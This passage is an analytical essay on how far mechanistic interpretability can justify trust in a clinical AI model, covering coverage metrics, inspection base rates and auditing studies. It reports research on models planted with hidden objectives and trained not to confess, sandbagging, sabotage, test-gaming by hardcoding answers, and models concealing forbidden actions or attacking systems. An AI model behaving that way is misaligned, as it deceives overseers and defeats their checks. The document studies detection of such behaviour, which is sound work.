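Suppose the inspectors keep looking and find no competing circuit. The one they have correctly shows that the baby's falling temperature and the pauses in his breathing both raised the sepsis score, and suppressing either feature lowers the score. But the circuit leaves out part of what the model computed. Whether that matters depends on how much is missing and on what the doctor wants to conclude.

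### How much of the computation researchers can account for

*Coverage* is the share of a model's relevant computation that an explanation accounts for. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues could estimate it only informally. Their graphs of Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warned that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

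There are now more exact measures. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba with 36 layers, and reported three of them in November 2026. One concerns reconstruction. If y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ the transcoder's version and ȳ the average output over many tokens, the *fraction of variance unexplained* is

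FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖².

A perfect transcoder would have an FVU of 0, and one that always gave the average output would have an FVU of 1. The best transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues compared left 27% of the variance unexplained. FVU is a ratio of squares, so the transcoder's typical error was about √0.27, or roughly half, of the typical distance between an output and the average.

Some researchers report an unsquared error instead, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) gives reconstruction errors of about 14% for one set of published autoencoders and 34% for another. Squaring these gives 2% and 12%, but they still can't be compared directly with the 27% because they are fractions of the whole activation, not of its variation around an average.

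The other two measures concern the attribution graph. The corrections that make a local replacement model match the original appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which nobody can label. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. All influence on the answer traces back to either the words of the prompt or the error nodes, and the *replacement score* is the share that starts from the prompt.

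On 100 prompts, Qwen3-8B's graphs had an average completeness of 0.90 and an average replacement score of 0.62. The same graphs can have both scores because small gaps compound over several steps. For example, if each step in a chain gets 90% of its influence from labelled features and the rest from an error node, then about 59% (0.9⁵) of the influence traces back to the prompt after five steps.

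Smaller models are easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training such transcoders, gives approximate figures for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with about a billion weights:

| | Small models, March 2026 | Qwen3-8B, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 20–30% | 27% |
| Completeness score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Replacement score | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The unexplained share varies widely between layers, which an average doesn't show. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, less than 4% in the last, and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder use more features in those middle layers reduced their unexplained share by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Middle layers tend to hold the more abstract features, so if a medical model has anything like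 an assessment of infection, it may well be in the layers that researchers can explain least.

More features would help, but slowly. Each doubling of their number removed about 11% of the remaining unexplained variance. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, assuming the trend holds far beyond the fourfold range that Zhuo and colleagues tested.

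Following earlier practice, they chose 100 prompts for which Qwen3-8B's top prediction was correct. The scores therefore measure only how well researchers can account for right answers, while the doctor is most worried about wrong ones.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has captured what matters to the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement that keeps an MLP's own units, silences all but the most active ones, and corrects the result with a trained linear map. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's with the simpler replacement. They infer that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. They also found that most transcoder features with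 no close match among the MLP's own units changed from one training run to the next, which makes it harder to justify presenting such a feature as the model's reason.

How often a replacement model agrees with the original depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for their 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on half of a varied set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts from the study's own tasks. The two studies also used different models and transcoders, so the difference between 50% and 98.7% doesn't measure progress. A hospital would need the figure for the model it uses, tested on notes like its own.

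The part of a model that an explanation leaves out may be more than noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes, which represent the unexplained part, severely disrupts the model. The explained part of such a circuit therefore depends on the unexplained part to work.

### Three conclusions from one circuit

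The doctor might draw any of these conclusions from the inspectors' circuit:

1. The falling temperature contributed to this score.
2. Nothing besides temperature and breathing made a real difference to it.
3. The model would judge another baby in the same way.

Researchers can show that the temperature contributed if they have a correct label and an intervention on this baby's case, without needing to understand the rest of the network. Haiku also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but the Texas features still helped produce the answer.

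Ruling out other influences is much harder. Suppose the model raises an alert when the sepsis score reaches 3.0, and the score is 4.0. The temperature feature contributes 1.5, the breathing feature 1.0, and error nodes the remaining 1.5. The inspectors can explain 2.5 of the 4.0 points, or 62.5%, which is about the replacement score for Qwen3-8B. Everything they say about temperature and breathing is true, but the model would not have raised an alert without the unexplained 1.5. If that part came from the doctor's order for a blood culture, the alert depended on her own suspicion.

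Real graphs are more complicated than this sum. The completeness and replacement scores measure how much influence is unexplained, but not whether that influence raises or lowers the answer's score. The unexplained parts might partly cancel out, or they might all have counted against the diagnosis. Even a perfect score would leave the attention patterns unexplained.

The doctor doesn't always need to rule out everything. If she is worried only about the culture order, someone can delete it from the notes and run the model again. This answers her question as long as the notes contain no other trace of the order.

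Even a complete explanation of how the model judged one baby wouldn't show whether it would judge another in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operating in certain contexts. The researchers suspect, but cannot guarantee, that it operates in others. When they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for the rhyme word active before the line began, which suggests that Haiku had planned the word, but they found them in only about half of the poems. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for some of the planned words, and the graphs could not show which.

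AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a clearer failure. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

So a partial explanation gives the doctor better grounds for doubting a score than for trusting it. If the inspectors find that the culture order raised the score, she can discount the score no matter how much of the network remains unexplained. If they don't find this effect, she learns little unless she knows how likely they were to find it if it was there.

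### A clean result when coverage is low

When the hospital's inspection caught 80% of shortcuts and falsely flagged 10% of sound models, a clean result raised the probability that the model's method was sound from 70% to 91%.

But perhaps the inspectors catch 80% of the shortcuts only in the part of the computation that their features cover, and only 31% of shortcuts lie in that part. Then they catch about 25% of all shortcuts. Among 1,000 models, clean results would come from 630 sound ones and 225 that use a shortcut, so the probability of a sound method after a clean result would be

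630 / (630 + 225) ≈ 74%.

The inspection has moved the hospital by four percentage points. Alarms lose much of their force as well, since they now come from 70 sound models and only 75 with shortcuts. With the earlier assumption that a sound method is right for 95% of babies and a shortcut for 60%, the results are:

| Share of shortcuts caught | Method sound, after a clean result | Method sound, after an alarm | Diagnosis right, after a clean result |
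|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 23% | 92% |
| 25% | 74% | 48% | 86% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the inspectors raise an alarm equally often for sound and unsound models, so their findings don't change the probability that the diagnosis is right.

Part of this loss comes from how the inspectors report their results. Suppose they can produce a readable account for only 300 of the 1,000 models, and that sound models are no more or less likely to be among the 300. Within those 300, the inspectors work as well as in the first example. They give a clean result to 189 sound models and 18 with shortcuts, so a model with a clean result is again 91% likely to be sound. For the other 700 models, the probability stays at 70%. If the inspectors report "no shortcut found" for all of those too, the clean group grows to 679 sound models and 228 with shortcuts, and the probability for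 a model in that group drops to 75%. If they instead report "we could not tell" for the 700, a model with a clean result is still 91% likely to be sound.

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this third result would be common. Whoever pays for the inspection would find it disappointing, so inspectors may feel some pressure to leave it out.

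### Hazards inside a model and in its output

Even when researchers can find the right information inside a model, the model may not use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in medical triage, the sorting of patients who need urgent care from those who don't. The study used 400 short case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency.

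Basu and colleagues trained a *linear probe* to recognise hazards from a weighted sum of Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activations. Given one hazardous case and one benign case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. Konrad and colleagues repeat the figure when they argue against treating mechanistic evidence as the test for deployment.

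The gap is probably real, but 53 points overstates it. That figure comes from subtracting a rate of detected hazards from a rate of correct rankings, and because the two rates measure different things, the difference has no clear meaning. The 45.1% detection rate also depends on a keyword search that missed answers such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the search, the measured rate rose to 72.9%.

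The 98.2%, a score for all 400 cases together, is also weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it looks. A physician wrote half of the cases and the other half were real patient messages, but 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician's half. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would rank a hazardous case above a non-hazardous one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. This doesn't show that the probe worked that way.

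Basu and colleagues then tried to make models act on the information, using four families of methods on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through labelled medical concepts. These are their main results:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
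| Patching one layer, at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction, at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B had much the same effect as changing the relevant ones. The autoencoder result is the most striking, because 3,695 features were statistically associated with hazards, yet strengthening the top 20 changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But their autoencoder was also weak. They trained it only on text from the 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at each token, whereas Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder used 360 across all 36 layers. Basu and colleagues accept that better tools might isolate hazards more effectively.

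The reason the model needed repair matters more to the doctor than the failure to repair it. If an inspector tells her that the sepsis model "represents infection", she may think that infection drove the score, but a probe can show only that the information is present in the model. If a probe signals a hazard and the model's answer is reassuring, she would do well to look at the patient herself. Basu and colleagues propose using a probe this way, as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review.

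### Idealisation and the whole system

Every scientific explanation leaves things out, so it would be unfair to reject one for that alone. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations of AI models against critics who objected that they are false of the model they describe. Fleisher compares them with idealised models in science, which contain deliberate falsehoods but still give understanding because they set aside factors that don't matter for the purpose at hand. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points without size and learn a good deal about how pressure depends on temperature.

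This seems right about understanding, and it fits the doctor's first conclusion well. She can learn that the temperature mattered from a diagram that omits almost everything else. But physicists know roughly the pressure above which the molecules' size starts to matter, and they then switch to another model. A circuit diagram doesn't show when its omissions start to matter. The omitted 38% of influence may be irrelevant for most babies but decisive for one born at 24 weeks.

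AI Frontiers supports this point by noting that a large model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, the model would not need to be so large. Much of the complexity presumably handles cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often where the risks arise. Short explanations may still be useful, but compression tends to discard exceptions first, and a hospital would particularly want to know about those.

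Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the opposite lesson and call for more mechanistic research. They object to the "divide-and-conquer" strategy of explaining AI, in which researchers develop separate methods for separate audiences and questions. A method such as LIME may show which inputs influenced one decision, but no number of such results explains how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into functions, locating the parts that carry them out, manipulating those parts, and working out how they operate together. They argue that people can anticipate how the network will behave in untested situations only after researchers have done this.

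CLIP is a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internal units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects.

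The example is good, but it arguably supports less than Kästner and Crook ask for. The researchers had found one family of units, and most of CLIP remained unexplained. This was enough to predict a new kind of failure, but not to conclude that CLIP had no other weaknesses of that kind, which seems to require explaining something like the whole system. Kästner and Crook accept that low-stakes systems need less explanation, and they admit that their approach may take far more time and labour than a ready-made method.

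### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers now disagree about whether to spend that labour. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in current research, including *ambitious* interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding of models, and *pragmatic* interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks and measures success on them.

Much of the movement has been towards pragmatism. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That December, the company's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted more broadly over the previous year, from reverse-engineering models to solving problems directly. The team chose problems where its skills gave it an advantage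 and used empirical feedback to judge its progress.

Anthropic had been the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them down into components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

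Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators often need to establish what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

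These are questions about what contributed to a particular action, and a partial account can answer them. An investigator can explain why a model attacked a server without showing that nothing else in the network mattered, but a hospital that wants assurance before it installs a model needs something close to that. The pragmatic turn is therefore a sensible response to the current tools, but it means less effort goes into the coverage that would make a clean inspection worth much more than 74%.

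Defenders of the ambitious programme can reply that nobody can judge such research by its foreseeable uses. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theory. AI Frontiers says funders should look instead at more than a decade of disappointing results. It recommends studying models from the top down, through patterns across many units, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

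The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. If hospitals and companies will rely heavily on models within two years, a theory that arrives in fifteen won't help them decide whether to do so. The Alignment Research Center still pursues its own version of the ambitious goal, which Christiano gives a 10% chance of success. Both approaches may be reasonable, but neither has yet produced a complete account of a model capable of reading a doctor's notes.

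### What readers add to an explanation

So far the doctor has drawn only the conclusions that the circuit supports. Experiments suggest that real readers are less careful, even when an explanation is entirely true.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on explanations of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Because these models are transparent, the researchers could be sure the explanations were faithful and any mistake came from the reader. Each participant saw four types of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a map of its decisions, a list of how important each input was, and a *counterfactual* (the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome). For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open.

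For every type of explanation, participants found it easier to recognise what it conveyed than what it left open. They understood lists of important inputs and maps of decisions most easily, but also read too much into them most often. Participants who overread an explanation were overconfident, while those who saw its limits tended to be less sure of themselves. A counterfactual can mislead in a similar way. If a model would have approved an applicant with a slightly higher income, a reader may infer that income is the most important input, though the explanation contains no information about importance.

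Circuit diagrams have much in common with the explanations that misled people most. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published diagrams as highly distilled and subjective simplifications, in which a few labelled boxes replace a far larger graph. A doctor who sees arrows from "falling temperature" and "pauses in breathing" to "sepsis" could easily conclude these were the model's only reasons. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly. For the sepsis model, that might mean giving the unexplained 38% its own box, sized in proportion to its influence.

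A more complete explanation would not remove the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw a complete and accurate account of how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the inputs and the result. People who saw the workings of a model with just two inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings did not lead people to follow it more closely, and it made them worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers think the extra information may have overloaded them.

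Studies with language models have had similar results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong.

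In that experiment, however, people relied less on wrong answers if the model gave its sources or if its explanation contained inconsistencies. A reader who notices inconsistencies may become more cautious, but she gets no such warning when a wrong answer comes with a smooth explanation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion when the maze was easy, but when it was hard, they accepted fewer if the explanation highlighted the AI's proposed route. Checking a hard maze from scratch is tedious, but it is easy to follow a highlighted line and see whether it runs through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues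 conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce overreliance if they make checking easy enough.

Some circuits would pass that test. If the inspectors say the score depended on a fall in temperature since midnight, the doctor can check the chart in seconds, and if the chart is flat she will know something is wrong. If they say it depended on a heart rate pattern that no doctor knows how to read, checking is as hard as it was before. She would still have a diagram on her screen, and the experiments give some reason to expect that it would make her trust the score more.

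## Whether inspection depends on a track record of its own

Inspection might not be a third ground for trust after all, if people believe in the inspectors' tools only because those tools have been right before. The objection goes like this:

1. The doctor has reason to believe an inspection's result only if she has reason to think the inspectors' tool is reliable.
2. The only reason to think the tool is reliable is that it gave right answers in cases where people already knew the truth.
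3. Right answers in known cases are a track record.
4. So when the doctor trusts a model because of an inspection, she is trusting a track record, one step removed.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point in a bracketed remark in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), an essay on handing most of the work on AI risk to AI systems. He relies mainly on behavioural tests to decide when that would be safe, but grants that other methods could help. He adds that people would presumably think such a method works only if it had passed a behavioural test in some other case and they had some reason to think the result transfers.

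A computational reliabilist, who thinks a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, can accept all this without difficulty. It matters more to someone who hoped inspection would help where track records are lacking.

### Calibrating an instrument

The same argument applies to a thermometer. People trust one because it gives the right reading in melting ice, and in warm water whose temperature they know from another instrument. The thermometer then has a track record, and a doctor can use it on a baby whose temperature nobody has taken before. The reading is new evidence about the baby, and it would have been different if the baby had been hotter. Someone can also check a telescope by reading the inscription on a distant tower, and then use it to discover a moon.

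Step 4 therefore conflates two claims. Inspection does depend on the tool's record, but it doesn't follow that the doctor learns nothing from inspection beyond what the *model's* record shows. The doctor couldn't use the model's record to distinguish the two sepsis models, because they always gave the same answers.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a result that makes the difference precise. Let D be a model's answers so far, V any explanation it gave for them, and W the output of an inspection tool. Someone has to predict the model's answer Y to a new question X. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

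√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the amount of information W carries about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If W only repeats what was in the model's answers, I is zero and inspection is useless for this purpose. The objection would need I to be zero for every tool, and nothing in its premises implies that.

Experiments are needed to find out how much a tool adds. The testers must know the truth about the test cases without using the tool. Some of the cases must have no faults, since a tool that always raises an alarm would catch every fault. There must also be some reason to expect the tool to work on new cases as it did on the known ones. Physics supplies that reason for a thermometer. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, whatever is warming it, so a thermometer tested in a bowl of water should also work on a baby.

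Interpretability researchers have much less theory to rely on. Premise 2 has exceptions, because someone who follows the argument behind a deductive estimate doesn't need a record to believe it. But nobody has such an argument for the tools that researchers use on large models. Known cases are also scarce, because when a real model has a hidden flaw, usually nobody knows about it. Researchers therefore make their own cases by training a flaw into a model. They call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

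### A planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the audit, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

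Three of the four teams succeeded, but they all examined the same model, so the result doesn't establish a 75% detection rate across different models.

People who have played the game once know the answer, so they can't replay it with different tools. AI agents can, because each run starts fresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the objective in 13% of runs, and that it tended to fixate on its first ideas. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many such runs. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability, and the results still concern a single hidden objective.

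### Audits with and without internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

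With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best overall result was 58.0%, using a tool in which a second model writes the beginnings of many texts and the model under investigation continues them without the usual chat format. This tool needs no access to the model's internals.

Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Honesty steering, which pushes a model's activations towards those typical of honest statements, made the agent less successful overall. Without it, the other four tools averaged about 51%. But text continuation reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the success rate by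 nearly four points.

Zhong and colleagues asked whether inspection helps people predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car, using between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining. A stronger language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. Its accuracy was:

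| Added to the ten decisions | Model not trained to explain | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

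Relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact influenced the decision, added about four to six points. This is direct evidence that an internal tool can contribute something the model's past answers do not. The tools that have received the most attention produced no reliable gain.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores reflect. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended far more on which fact it was. A doctor using a tool like the logit lens might learn that the notes mention temperature, when she wanted to know whether temperature affected the diagnosis.

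The test closest to her own situation is medical. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Another language model investigated 163 biased versions, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoder features all helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

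Without internal tools, the investigator did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. So a hospital might need inspection most for biases that never appear in a model's reasoning. Age bias was the hardest of the three to find, and steering did harm there.

### Known cases that somebody made

How well a tool does on these tests depends on how the flaw got into the model. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in small open models: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Then they looked for the habits with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

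In most cases, the habit was much easier to find in some versions than in others. The ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the tool and the model, but two patterns were fairly consistent. Habits that the researchers had mixed into a model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards, were often harder to find. Habits that a second model had picked up by learning from the first one's answers were generally much harder still.

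Researchers can't assume that an inspection method finds naturally arising flaws at the same rate as planted ones, because its results can differ for equally serious flaws depending on how they arose. That would normally be a reason to discard the method, but researchers don't have a better one.

Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the published detection rates are upper limits, as they would be if planted flaws were always too easy to find. They re-examined 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models and found that the training had damaged them. By an automated score, the models' general conversation was only 86% as good as the unmodified model's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method and the same hidden rules, the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities recovered most.

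The logit lens may therefore have done badly in the original test partly because the models were in poor condition. This evidence is correlational, and the pattern isn't uniform. Among the medical models with the gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Artificial test cases can apparently make a tool look better or worse than it is, and nobody yet knows how to correct for this.

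### Detection rates and false alarms

In the first hospital example, the inspectors caught 80% of shortcuts. Putting the audits' success rates in place of that figure, and keeping the starting probability of 70% and the false-alarm rate of 10%, gives:

| Source of the detection rate | Flaws caught | Method sound, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game, single agent | 13% | 71% |
| Anthropic's game, pooled agents | 42% | 78% |
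| AuditBench, easiest models, chat only | 40.2% | 78% |
| AuditBench, easiest models, average internal tool | 46.9% | 80% |
| AuditBench, easiest models, text continuation | 86.6% | 94% |

On the models where internal tools helped most, a clean result with the average internal tool justifies two percentage points more confidence than a clean result from chat alone.

Even these figures depend on the 10%, which is still a guess. AuditBench can't replace it with a measurement, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses, as it would even for a sound model. If inspectors caught 46.9% of shortcuts but also flagged half of all sound models, a clean result would slightly lower the probability that a model is sound, from 70% to 69%.

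False alarms happen in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models under honesty steering often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

Some audits do penalise false alarms. In each game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepares five models and another has to find the ones that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. To win outright, the second team must put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that sandbags and at 50% or less for every model that doesn't, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee can follow.

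*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included sound models. A human auditor working with an automated agent examined five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. He identified all three and did not flag the two sound models. Working alone, the agent caught one of the three.

That is a perfect score, but on only five models. By the calculation behind the 3/n limit for rare errors, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms out of two with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The audit also tested only behaviour, so it doesn't calibrate any internal tool. The hospital would need a similar test of its inspectors, with dozens of models of each kind.

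### Explanations written by other models

Many tools for inspecting a model's internals, such as activation oracles, now produce output written by another AI model. Oracles were one of the two strongest internal tools in AuditBench. In a version of Llama with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an oracle.

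Each model in the process is one more thing to trust. The oracle must describe the activation correctly, the agent must interpret the description correctly, and the model that labels features or grades the result must do so correctly. If three such steps each went right 90% of the time, independently, all three would go right only 73% of the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a failure at the second step. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agents usually didn't follow it up and instead asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

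Premise 2 of the objection fits AI-written explanations very well. Nobody can follow how an oracle turns a list of numbers into a sentence, so people can only go by how often its sentences have been right. Inspecting the oracle with a second oracle would move the doubt to the second one, as Durán and Jongsma complained about interpretable predictors. The oracle's errors also may not be independent of the model's, because an oracle usually learns to read a model closely related to itself. If both have the same blind spot, the description could leave out exactly what the inspectors are looking for.

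But inspectors can use a description without trusting it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent's interpretability tool suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested the model and confirmed that it did. After that, the finding no longer depended on the tool's reliability.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong for alarms that someone can check, such as a report that the sepsis score depends on the culture orders. A report that finds no problem gives the hospital nothing specific to check, and people can learn how far to trust it only from cases where they know the answer.

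### Claims that could fail

One way to rely less on planted flaws is to hold each explanation to stricter standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can serve to evaluate models only if its claims meet three scientific standards. A claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning a specific test could prove it wrong; *reproducible*, meaning repeated analyses and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism; and *predictive*, meaning it implies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

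Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a particular neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man a doctor. The neuron might stand for "doctor", which would mean the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it might stand for "male", which may be harmless. Both readings fit the training data, and both could pass a reproducibility test. They differ only in what they predict for other sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

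Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They give sparse autoencoders a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail them on reproducibility. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which must reach their answers through expert-labelled concepts, produce claims that are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention maps fail on all three. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and don't cover circuit tracing separately.

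Prediction is the standard most relevant to the objection, because it lets inspectors test an explanation on the model they are inspecting. Before anyone deletes the culture orders, the inspectors could write down which of a hundred babies' scores will fall below the alert threshold. If they name the right babies, the hospital has good evidence for the explanation, even if the tool that produced it has never been tested on a planted flaw.

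Greenblatt would be right to call this a behavioural test, but the inspectors can succeed at it in cases where the model fails. They can correctly predict that the model will miss certain babies' infections, and a doctor who knows which babies those are knows something she couldn't have learned from any overall success rate.

Clean reports can also imply predictions. If the score depends only on temperature and breathing, deleting anything else from the notes should not change the score. Each deletion that has no effect supports the report a little. But nobody can try every combination, and people will mostly test the influences they already suspect.

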